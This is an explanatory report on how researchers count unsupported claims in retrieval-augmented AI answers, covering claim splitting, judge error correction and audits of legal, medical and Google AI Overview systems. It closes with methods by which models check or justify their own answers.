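To test whether retrieval reduces unsupported claims, researchers have to count them, and two careful teams can get very different figures from the same answers. Researchers usually split each answer into claims and pair each claim with its evidence. A person or a model then judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it, and the researchers count the verdicts.

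### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the benefits office's model writes, "Your payment fell in May because of the spring review." This sentence contains three claims: the payment fell in May, the office reviews payments in spring, and the review caused the fall. The retrieved records support the first two but not the third, so one claim in three is unsupported. A judge who treated the whole sentence as one claim would call it unsupported and report a rate of 100%.

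Researchers often use a language model to split answers into claims. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7 to put one factual assertion in each claim, replace pronouns so that the claim made sense alone, and leave out hedges and framing. A second model, GPT-5.4, then compared each claim with the passages the answer had cited for it. It labeled the claim "supported", "partial", "contradicted" or, if the passages did not address it, "unsupported".

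Errors can arise when an answer is split into claims, before anyone judges those claims. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) had a legal expert review 968 claims that software had extracted from answers about European and Luxembourg law. The expert accepted 838 (86.6%).

Some studies use larger units. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) checked Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, and treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. A statement counted as supported if the cited pages backed at least half of its factual sentences. If the benefits model had written its three claims as three sentences in one paragraph, this rule would have counted the whole paragraph as supported, and the unsupported rate would be zero.

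The count also depends on whether a judge compares each claim with the passages the answer cites, everything the system retrieved, or a reference answer. Das and colleagues counted a claim as a hallucination only if neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer supported it. When GPT-4 answered questions about the GDPR using BM25 search, 2.9% of its claims met that definition. Another 4.7% matched the reference answer but had no support in the retrieved passages, so the unsupported share based on the passages alone would be 7.6%.

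Even when the evidence is settled, "support" can mean several things. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) gives the example of a text that says a cat sat on a mat. The text supports the claim that an animal sat on the mat only if the judge adds that a cat is an animal, which few people would dispute. But if a quarterly report describes rising revenue and the model concludes that the company is doing well, the judge has to decide what "doing well" means. A yes-or-no label does not distinguish this conclusion from a direct quotation.

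Human judges are slow and expensive, so most large studies use software. Some use programs trained to tell whether one text follows from another, and others instruct a general language model to judge. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tested a method that removes the retrieved passages and measures how much less probable each sentence becomes. The method was less accurate than a language model judge but could run on about one forty-seventh of the computation. It did worst on short factual answers, which a model can often give from memory.

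### Counting claims and counting answers

The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. A long answer offers more chances for a mistake, so a low claim-level rate can go with a high answer-level rate. If every answer had *n* claims, and each claim had the same independent chance *r* of being unsupported, then

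answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, report claim-level and answer-level rates for the systems in their legal benchmark. GPT-5 with BM25 search made an average of 17.9 claims per answer about the GDPR, with a claim-level rate of 1.5%. The formula gives an answer-level rate of 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%, compared with the observed 20.1%.

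The observed answer-level rate is lower partly because the errors clustered. Of the 149 answers, 119 had no unsupported claims, 15 had one, 11 had two, three had three and one had five. The answers also varied widely in length, which lowers the rate even when errors are independent, because long answers are more likely to contain several errors and an answer with several counts only once.

These counts add up to 51 unsupported claims among about 2,670, which is 1.9%, not the published 1.5%. The published figure therefore seems to be an average of each answer's own rate, which gives a claim in a short answer more weight than a claim in a long one. With 1.9%, the formula predicts an answer-level rate of 29%, so the gap between prediction and observation is wider than it is with 1.5%.

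The two rates can also rank systems differently:

| Model and search method | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4, BM25 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, BM25 | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4, vector search | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |

With BM25, GPT-4 did better than Mixtral-8x7B by the claim-level rate but much worse by the answer-level rate. GPT-4's own claim-level rate hardly depended on the search method, but its answers were about twice as long with BM25, so more of them contained an error. The claim-level rate may matter most to an editor who plans to check every sentence, because it shows how much there is to fix, while someone who will act on a whole answer without checking it has more reason to use the answer-level rate.

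Das and colleagues also give "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims. On the French-language civil law questions, GPT-5 with BM25 has a strict claim-level rate of 6.1% and an ordinary rate of 1.2%. The strict rate should be no higher than the ordinary one, because unsupported claims include contradicted ones, so the two rates presumably come from checking the claims against different texts.

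### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of supported claims it marks as supported. Its specificity is the share of unsupported claims it marks as unsupported. Researchers can estimate both by having people check a sample of its verdicts.

Suppose the evidence supports 900 of 1,000 claims, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It correctly passes 810 of the supported claims and wrongly passes 20 of the other 100. It therefore reports that 83% of claims are supported and 17% are not, although the true unsupported rate is 10%. In general,

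observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.83 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.7, which recovers the 90%. Epidemiologists introduced the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test.

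Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. With the judge in the example, it is too low when the true rate of support is above two thirds and too high when the true rate is below that. It also understates differences. If retrieval raised the true share of supported claims by 10 points, the measured share would rise by only 7.

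Agnoli and colleagues applied the correction to 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews about health. HallOumi, the small open model they used as a judge, marked 47.1% as supported. Two people then judged 100 statements. They found support for 67, and HallOumi marked 51 of those as supported, a sensitivity of 76.1%. Of the 33 without support, it marked 30 as unsupported, a specificity of 90.9%. The corrected share of supported statements is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%.

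The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements. The uncorrected interval, 46.1% to 48.2%, is much narrower only because it does not account for the judge's errors. The two people also judged different statements, so the study does not show how often they would have agreed.

The correction fails when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero and magnifies small errors in the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the denominator can also differ between the systems being compared. When Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models with a single human-checked sample could produce a confident result in favour of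 the worse one. A study that compares answers with and without retrieval runs the same risk if it checks the judge on only one of the two sets.

### A judge that saw only part of the evidence

Cochran's comparison, run in May 2026, shows how a judge can favour one system by accident. Two systems answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers in the ordinary way, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had written from the papers. Cochran registered the hypotheses and scoring rules in advance but added the claim-level analysis afterwards.

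The scoring script passed only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage to the judge. The retrieval system cited passages of about 2,500 characters and the wiki system excerpts of about 430. The cut therefore removed evidence for 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki system's 241. Cochran later ran the same judge on the full passages:

| Verdict on cited claims | Retrieval, cut passages | Retrieval, full passages | Wiki, first run | Wiki, rerun |
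|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 18.9% | 53.8% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Unsupported | 34.1% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

Restoring the full text of the cut passages reversed the comparison of supported claims, and Cochran withdrew the conclusion that the wiki's citations were better. Ordinary variation between runs explains little of the shift. Repeating the judgments with the passages still cut changed 19 of the retrieval system's 132 verdicts, while restoring the full text changed 57.

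A human check exposed the fault. Repeating the judgments could not have done so, because the judge's verdicts were fairly consistent from one run to the next. Two annotators read the full passages for 100 claims and agreed on whether the passages supported the claim in 94 cases. The original judge's verdicts matched one annotator's on only 54 claims and the other's on 50. After the repair, they matched on 69 and 65, still short of the 70% that Cochran had required in advance.

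The repaired figure of 53.8% is probably also too low, because both annotators found support for 78% of the sampled retrieval claims. Cochran had told the judge to be strict, and nearly all the remaining disagreements were over claims that the annotators rated as supported and the judge rated as partial. For the wiki, the annotators found support for 78% and 86% of the sampled claims, so the sample does not show that either system's citations were better.

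### Other choices that change the rate

A judge has no source to check an uncited claim against, so some studies drop these claims and others count them as unsupported. In Cochran's corrected results, the wiki system has the lower unsupported rate among cited claims, at 7.1% against 12.1% for the retrieval system. If uncited claims count as unsupported, the retrieval system has the lower rate, at 22.7% against 29.1%, because the wiki system left more of its claims uncited. The health study's headline figure also excludes uncited factual statements, which made up 20.8% of all statements. Counting them as unsupported would lower the uncorrected share of supported statements from 47.1% to 33.4%.

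Counting partial support can also reverse a ranking. The judge rated 31.1% of the retrieval system's cited claims and 51.0% of the wiki's as partially supported. Retrieval leads by 53.8% to 41.5% when only full support counts, but the wiki leads by 92.5% to 84.9% when partial support is included.

A model that declines to answer makes no unsupported claim. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, declines 40 and makes an unsupported claim in 12 of its 60 answers. Its answer-level rate is 12% if calculated over all questions, but 20% if calculated over only the answers given. A developer could lower the first figure by making the model decline more often, so readers also need to know how many answerable questions it declined.

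Unlike a fixed corpus, a web page can change or disappear after the model has used it. The judge may then mark a claim as unsupported when the original page supported it, or the reverse. Agnoli and colleagues used archived copies when other ways of fetching a page failed, but an archived copy may differ from what Google's model read. Saving the text when the system answers avoids this problem, though an outside researcher may not have access to that text.

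Agnoli and colleagues set a statement aside if at least one of its cited pages was unreadable and the readable ones did not support it. This affected 10.9% of all statements. The rule slightly favours Google, because a statement with an unreadable page could count as supported but never as unsupported. Depending on what the unreadable pages contained, the uncorrected share of supported statements could be between 38.8% and 56.5%.

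### What a reported rate should state

Readers can compare two published rates only if each study states:

- what it counted as one claim, who or what split the answers, and how many claims an average answer contained
- whether the rate is claim-level or answer-level, and whether a claim-level rate pools all claims or averages over answers
- which evidence the judge compared with each claim, whether it saw all of that evidence, and when the researchers saved it
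- how the study treated partial support, uncited claims, abstentions and unreadable pages
- who or what the judge was, its sensitivity and specificity for each system, and the size of the human-checked sample
- the rate before and after correction, with a confidence interval that includes the judge's errors

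## Whether retrieval reduces unsupported claims

Even a careful audit of a system that already uses retrieval cannot show whether retrieval reduced unsupported claims. If 10% of the system's claims are unsupported, the rate without retrieval could have been 40% or 5%. To measure the effect, researchers have to put the same questions to a model with and without retrieval.

Comparing answers with and without retrieval is difficult because a model answering from memory has no retrieved passages to check its claims against. Some researchers count false statements instead of unsupported ones. Others check both sets of answers against the same reference document, which gives the model with retrieval a large advantage if it can search that document. This is a fair test for a hospital that wants answers from its own guideline, but a poor predictor of performance on questions that no single document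 answers.

### Tests with the model held fixed

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest measured reduction. The researchers asked several models questions from a German clinical guideline on oral and maxillofacial surgery, with and without passages from the guideline, and an automated judge marked the answers. Providing the passages reduced what the researchers call content-level hallucination from 42% to 4%.

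In an initial comparison of different models, the one with access to the guideline scored 34% higher. Differences between the models could have explained that gap, so a later test compared each model with and without the guideline. Access to the guideline raised accuracy by 0.64 points on the judge's scale (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). Most of the gain came from the weaker models. For models that were already strong, it was small or not statistically significant.

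A pilot with 20 questions from a second guideline, on jaw damage linked to drugs that slow bone loss, gave nearly the same result, with hallucination falling from 40% to 4%. But both guidelines belong to the same specialty and contained the answers to the questions. A benefits office whose files do not record why a payment changed would not see such a fall. Differences in the judge's errors between the two sets of answers are probably too small to explain a tenfold drop.

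Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, used questions about contrast media, the substances that make organs and blood vessels show up on scans, to test a model that a hospital could run on its own computers. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* that the model hallucinated in some of the scenarios without retrieval and in none with it. The true rate with retrieval could still be above zero. If there were 100 scenarios, for instance, finding no hallucinations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

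The model was Llama 3.2 11B, according to *Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging*. It is much smaller than the models behind the main commercial chatbots and presumably contains less information about contrast media, so retrieval had more room to improve its answers.

Yuan and colleagues also credit *MEGA-RAG*, a system for public health questions, with hallucination rates more than 40% lower than those of a model without retrieval. That system combines vector search, word matching and a database of medical relationships, and then refines its answer using the evidence. The reduction may therefore owe as much to the refinement as to the search. The main measures were also accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, recall is the share of the right answers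 that it finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

None of these measures checks whether the retrieved evidence supports a claim, so the 40% is better read as a reduction in wrong answers.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies from before May 2025, 18 of them on retrieval, and reports that retrieval reduces hallucinations by 30–50%. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of 42% to between 21% and 29%, not to 4%.

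Basu and Huynh gave a range instead of a pooled average because the studies differed too much in design and measures. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality. Seven were themselves systematic reviews, so the same experiment may have been counted more than once. Basu and Huynh also define hallucinations as "factually incorrect yet plausible outputs", a definition based on whether an output is true, not whether evidence supports it.

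### Tests that measured only accuracy

Accuracy tests are only indirect evidence about unsupported claims, because support and truth can differ, but they cover more models.

Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 70 studies and found no standard way of evaluating such systems. One of the larger evaluations they describe used multiple-choice medical questions:

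| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.69% | 71.57% | 28% |
| Mixtral | 61.42% | 69.48% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 73.44% | 79.97% | 25% |

GPT-4 gained the fewest percentage points from retrieval, but it also had the fewest errors to correct. Retrieval removed about a quarter of its errors, about the same share as for the weaker models. A small gain in points for a strong model does not necessarily mean retrieval has stopped working.

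*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* covers 25 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and o3. The researchers compared answers produced from memory, with ordinary retrieval, and with a multi-step method that breaks a question into possible diagnoses and searches for evidence on each. They report that the multi-step method consistently improved diagnostic accuracy on 104 expert-selected questions. But this method adds reasoning as well as retrieval, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

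Retrieval has also made answers worse. Rewthamrongsris and others asked three proprietary models which patients should receive antibiotics to prevent infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. According to Yuan and colleagues, retrieval left one model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered that of the other two. One possible cause is that the retrieved passages were on topic but lacked the answer. Such passages also caused Gemma to make more errors.

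The study by Yuan and colleagues, published in October 2026, also had uneven results. They gave seven open models a description of a seizure and asked which of seven brain regions it had started in. Retrieval supplied three similar past cases with their answers, as worked examples rather than source documents. The researchers also shuffled the order of the regions, and compared the results with those of the same models using neither technique. Accuracy rose significantly for only one model, Mistral-7B, by 8.1 percentage points. It fell by 18.1 points for OpenBioLLM-8B and 8.8 for Med42-v2-8B, both of which had extra medical training.

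The method looked better on weighted F1, which weights each region by its number of cases. Six of the seven models improved, although the evidence was statistically convincing for only four. Two regions made up more than 86% of the cases, so a model could score well on this measure and still miss nearly every seizure that began in a rarer region.

The researchers then checked how much the retrieved cases revealed about the correct answers. They built a simple program, with no language model, that found the most similar past cases and copied their answers. It scored 55.72 on weighted F1, higher than any of the seven models in any set-up. But 471 of the 1,268 cases had exactly the same wording as at least one other case, so the program could often find a duplicate. Its score fell to 50.43 when the researchers excluded identical descriptions, and to 48.97 when they also excluded other cases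 from the same publication.

The language models retrieved their examples from the same data before this correction, so duplicates probably inflated their gains too. A new patient would rarely have a duplicate in the hospital's records. Other retrieval tests have the same weakness if the corpus contains the test questions or close copies of them.

### Legal research tools against GPT-4

Sellers of legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval had reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims by putting more than 200 preregistered legal questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4 and reviewing the answers by hand.

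An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly stated that a source supported something. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so on 17% to 33% of questions. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

Tools with similar hallucination rates differed in how often they gave a full answer. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that it declined to answer or did not properly cite its claims. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI and more than 40% for Practical Law. Westlaw's tool, which was accurate on 42% of all questions and hallucinated on 33%,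 has a rate close to Practical Law's when its incomplete answers are also excluded.

This comparison suggests that tools with retrieval did better than a general chatbot of the time. It does not show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because the commercial tools may also have used different models, instructions and filters. Earlier research found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries, but it used different questions, so subtracting the new rates from the old ones would not give the effect of retrieval either. The new rates come from tests in 2024 and are now out of date.

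Magesh and colleagues also explain that retrieval is hard in law because many legal questions have no single document that answers them, and a passage with the right words may come from the wrong state or no longer be in force. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search of court opinions can easily return a case that has since been overruled, and an answer based on it would be wrong even though a retrieved source supports it.

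### What remains in legal answers

Das and colleagues ran a more recent audit of eight legal systems, published in August 2026. The systems pair four models with two search methods, BM25 word matching and a vector search called E5. The table gives their answer-level rates for questions about the GDPR in English and about civil law in French:

| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, vector search | Civil law, BM25 | Civil law, vector search |
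|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

The rates range from 8.3% to 48.3%, although every system uses retrieval. No search method is best for all the models. Vector search lowered GPT-4's rate on both sets of questions but raised GPT-5's on both. Longer answers do not explain GPT-5's higher rate on the GDPR questions, since its answers contained about half as many claims with vector search as with BM25. A law firm that changes its model may therefore need to retest its search method, even if the documents stay the same.

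The systems did particularly poorly on false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. Only 13 of the benchmark's 317 questions were of this kind, so Das and colleagues also tested the systems on 142 new questions written by legal experts. False-premise questions led to high rates of unsupported claims in that set too.

Retrieval may not help when a question contains a false premise, as an example from Magesh and colleagues suggests. A user's question to Ask Practical Law AI wrongly implied that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the US Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the error and added further false information about the case. A search will probably return passages about the decision, but unless one lists how the justices voted, the model has no evidence that the user is mistaken.

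Das and colleagues found fewer unsupported claims in answers to the sort of questions a legal expert would ask than in answers to the sort officials or ordinary citizens would ask. Tests that use only experts' questions may therefore overstate how reliable a public service will be for its users.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google says its AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on web pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this on 55,393 searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, using Google's public lists of trending US queries. An overview appeared for 7,583 of the searches.

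Their software split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, and for 4.1% (figures are rounded), a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with each other. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. At least one unsupported claim appeared in 58% of the overviews.

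Xu and colleagues give two reasons to think that 11.0% is too high. The first is that some pages, such as weather forecasts, changed before the researchers could read them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the software found support for only 48% of claims. Searches about school closures had the same problem.

The researchers also did not collect pages from social media and video sites such as Reddit and YouTube, which overviews often cite. About 60% of the claims that seemed contradicted or missing came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If all those claims had support on pages the researchers did not read, the unsupported share would be about 5.3%. That assumption strongly favors Google, so the true share is probably between 5.3% and the reported figure.

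Other choices lowered the rate. The software counted a claim as supported even if the pages backed it only vaguely or indirectly. One overview, for example, said when the 2026 Oscars would end, but the cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. Counting all such claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%. The software also missed about a sixth of the facts when it split the overviews into claims, and nobody checked those facts.

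The medical audit by Agnoli and colleagues found far less support in the same product. Even after correction, about 43% of the cited statements were unsupported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

The two audits differ in several ways:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
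|---|---|---|
| Overviews collected | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Trending searches, often a few words | Realistic health questions, median 31 words |
| Unit | One fact | One paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages checked | All pages the overview cited | Only pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |

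To explain the gap, Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and the different judge. The subject alone cannot explain it, because health was the best category in the other audit, with 94.8% of claims supported, though this figure comes from only 74 overviews. Question length probably explains little of the gap. When they kept only short questions without follow-ups, the uncorrected share of supported statements rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. Even for the questions they classed as least complex, it was only 52.2%. Trending searches are even shorter and simpler, so the questions may still explain some of the gap.

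Errors by the judge, HallOumi, explain part of the gap, since correcting for them lowers the unsupported share by almost ten points. The company that makes HallOumi also used it in an evaluation that the New York Times reported in April 2026, and found support for 67% of statements. The unsupported third is well above 11%, so the difference between the audits is not limited to one set of health questions.

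The rule for matching claims to citations may matter most. An overview typically cited about eight pages. If the third page supports a claim but the link beside the claim leads to the fifth, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues would not. The first rule tests whether the information appears anywhere in the overview's sources, while the second tests whether a reader will find it by clicking the link, which is more useful to a parent who wants to check medical advice quickly. Nobody has applied both rules to the same overviews, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from this choice.

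### Good sources, supported claims and right answers

Xu and colleagues found that source quality and claim support were largely independent, which suggests that citing better websites would not be enough for Google to prevent most unsupported claims. On existing credibility ratings from 0 to 1, the sites cited in Google's overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary first-page results. The overviews still contained unsupported claims because a model can misreport a reliable page as easily as an unreliable one.

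Support was also a poor predictor of medical accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against lists of points that doctors had written for each question. These scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of supported statements in each overview. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. For about 2,000 questions, the doctors had named specific wrong or dangerous claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them.

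These results do not show that retrieval was useless. Google chose when to cite sources and did so less often for long, complex and risky questions, so the overviews with and without citations answered different kinds of questions. The model may also have relied partly on its training data, or the retrieved pages may have lacked what the doctors wanted. Agnoli and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no answers from the same Google model without retrieval.

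### Audits of other search tools

Earlier audits found higher rates of unsupported output. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical references by Wu and others, which introduced a checking method called SourceCheckup. According to their summary, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of "response statements" from models with web access. However, "not fully supported" would more naturally describe whole answers than single statements. If the figure refers to answers, it is more comparable to the 58% of overviews that contained an unsupported claim than to the 11.0% of claims that were unsupported.

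*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a simpler test by researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts that returned the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

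The tools often gave a wrong or speculative answer when they should have declined to answer. Some invented links, and others cited copies of an article on another site. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations. Access to live search was not enough to make these tools cite correctly in early 2025. However, the test asked them to identify excerpts, which few people do, so it did not measure how often ordinary answers contain unsupported claims.

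### How large a reduction the evidence supports

The evidence that retrieval greatly reduces unsupported claims is strongest when the corpus is small, reliable and contains the answer. Under those conditions, the German guideline test supports a reduction of about 90%, and the radiology result also suggests a reduction for a small model. These are only a few tests in narrow areas of medicine, and the reduction would likely be smaller in a hospital with a different specialty or messier records.

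Basu and Huynh's 30–50% is a reasonable rough estimate for health questions more broadly, for models up to early 2025, but it applies more to false statements than to unsupported ones. In law, retrieval tools did better than GPT-4 in 2024, but no figure from that comparison isolates the effect of retrieval. The antibiotic and seizure tests give reason to doubt that retrieval improves every model, although they measured accuracy, not support.

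These studies do not show that retrieval reduces unsupported claims in answers drawn from the open web, because the audits of Google and the other search tools included no comparison without retrieval. They do show that retrieval has not eliminated such claims. Even on the assumptions most favorable to Google, about one in twenty claims in its overviews was unsupported in spring 2026.

The evidence is most limited for the strongest models of late 2026. They can probably reproduce more of a public guideline from training than the tested models could, so they may make fewer errors that retrieval could correct. But no model's training data can include the reason one claimant's payment fell last month. Retrieval should therefore help most with private and recent records, yet nearly all of these comparisons used published medical or legal knowledge.

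## Making the model justify or check its answer

Retrieval still leaves some unsupported claims, so developers often have the model justify or check its answer. Some methods bring in new evidence, while others only have the model reread what it already has. In the benefits example, the model wrongly blamed the spring review. Rereading its two records could show that neither gives a reason, but only another search could find the note about the claimant's new wages.

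### Four designs

A model can write its reasons before its answer. Given the question and any retrieved passages, it writes a chain of thought and then an answer that continues from that text.

A model can also attach a quotation or citation to each claim. The system retrieves passages, and the model selects the relevant sentences, then writes each claim with a pointer to the text it is based on. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that choosing the quotations first reduces the work of checking claims later, but that the answer may omit a valid fact if the model overlooks the sentence containing it.

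Another design splits a finished draft into claims and checks each one against retrieved evidence. *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents, does this for every section:

1. A model writes the section from retrieved passages.
2. A second model splits the section into claims.
3. The system searches for the five passages closest to each claim.
4. A program that judges whether one text follows from another labels each claim supported, unsupported or contradicted.
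5. If too few claims pass, the system turns the failed ones into new searches, and a model rewrites only the sentences that failed.

The system repeats this up to three times.

Developers can also train a model to judge its own passages and sentences as it writes. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added special tokens to a model's vocabulary for this purpose. Their system writes one sentence at a time:

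1. The model predicts whether a search would help with the next sentence.
2. If so, the system retrieves several passages. The model judges the relevance of each and writes a candidate sentence from it.
3. The model judges whether the passage supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all, and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5.
4. The software scores the candidates and keeps the best.

The score adds these judgments to the probability of the sentence:

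score = p(sentence | question, passage, earlier text) + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness

Developers choose the weights, so a hospital could raise w₂ to favor well-supported sentences.

In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do something similar in one pass. The model judges whether the retrieved passages are relevant, copies out key sentences with a reason for citing each, and then writes a short analysis and an answer.

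| Design | What the model or checker works from | New evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the answer | The model's memory and any passages in the prompt | No |
| Quotations or citations | Passages already retrieved | No |
| Draft checked claim by claim | Passages retrieved for each claim | Yes |
| Trained judgment, Self-RAG | Passages retrieved during writing | Yes, when the model asks for a search |
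| Trained judgment, self-reasoning | Passages already retrieved | No |

### What a check gains and loses

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and the evidence does not support 4 of them. A check removes half of the unsupported claims but also wrongly removes 5% of the sound ones. That leaves 2 unsupported claims and, on average, 15.2 of the 16 sound ones. The unsupported share falls from 20% to 2/17.2, or about 11.6%. In general,

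new unsupported share = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

where u is the unsupported share before the check, c is the share of unsupported claims that the check catches, and f is the share of sound claims that it wrongly removes.

Over five such answers, the check would remove ten unsupported claims and four sound ones. It would do less to reduce the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim. If the check has an independent one-in-two chance of catching each unsupported claim, it would catch all four in only one answer out of 16.

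The same check is a worse tradeoff for a better model. If only 2% of the model's claims are unsupported before the check, the check removes 10 unsupported claims and 49 sound ones from every 1,000.

Rewriting a claim can save content that deletion would lose. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of handling the 3,014 of 7,926 claims that a checker flagged. Deleting them kept 62.0% of the original number of claims. Replacing them with text from the source, where possible, kept 71.6%. Having a model rewrite them, subject to a final check, kept 79.3%. These figures do not measure how many of the lost claims were sound. A good test of revision therefore reports both how many claims gained support and how much supported content survived, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* recommends.

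### Checking from memory

Chain-of-Verification, an early method, has a model check its own answer without outside evidence. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to test the draft, answer those questions and then revise. In one of their examples, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, but a direct question about her birthplace gets the answer Chicago. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's draft lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the questions about single names correctly.

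On biographies, the share of facts that passed an automated fact-check rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages gives a fall from about 7.3 to 3.5 unsupported facts per biography, and from 9.3 to 8.8 supported ones. This is close to the worked example, since biographies lost about half of their unsupported facts and 5% of their supported ones. Lists of names lost more of both. The number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right names fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

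The method worked better when the model could not see its draft while answering the test questions, because it tended to repeat mistakes it could see. Hiding the draft raised the biography score from 60.8% to 63.7%, and adding a separate step to compare the answers with the draft raised it to 71.4%. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that simply telling another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to think step by step did not help, as its score went from 41.3% to 41.1%.

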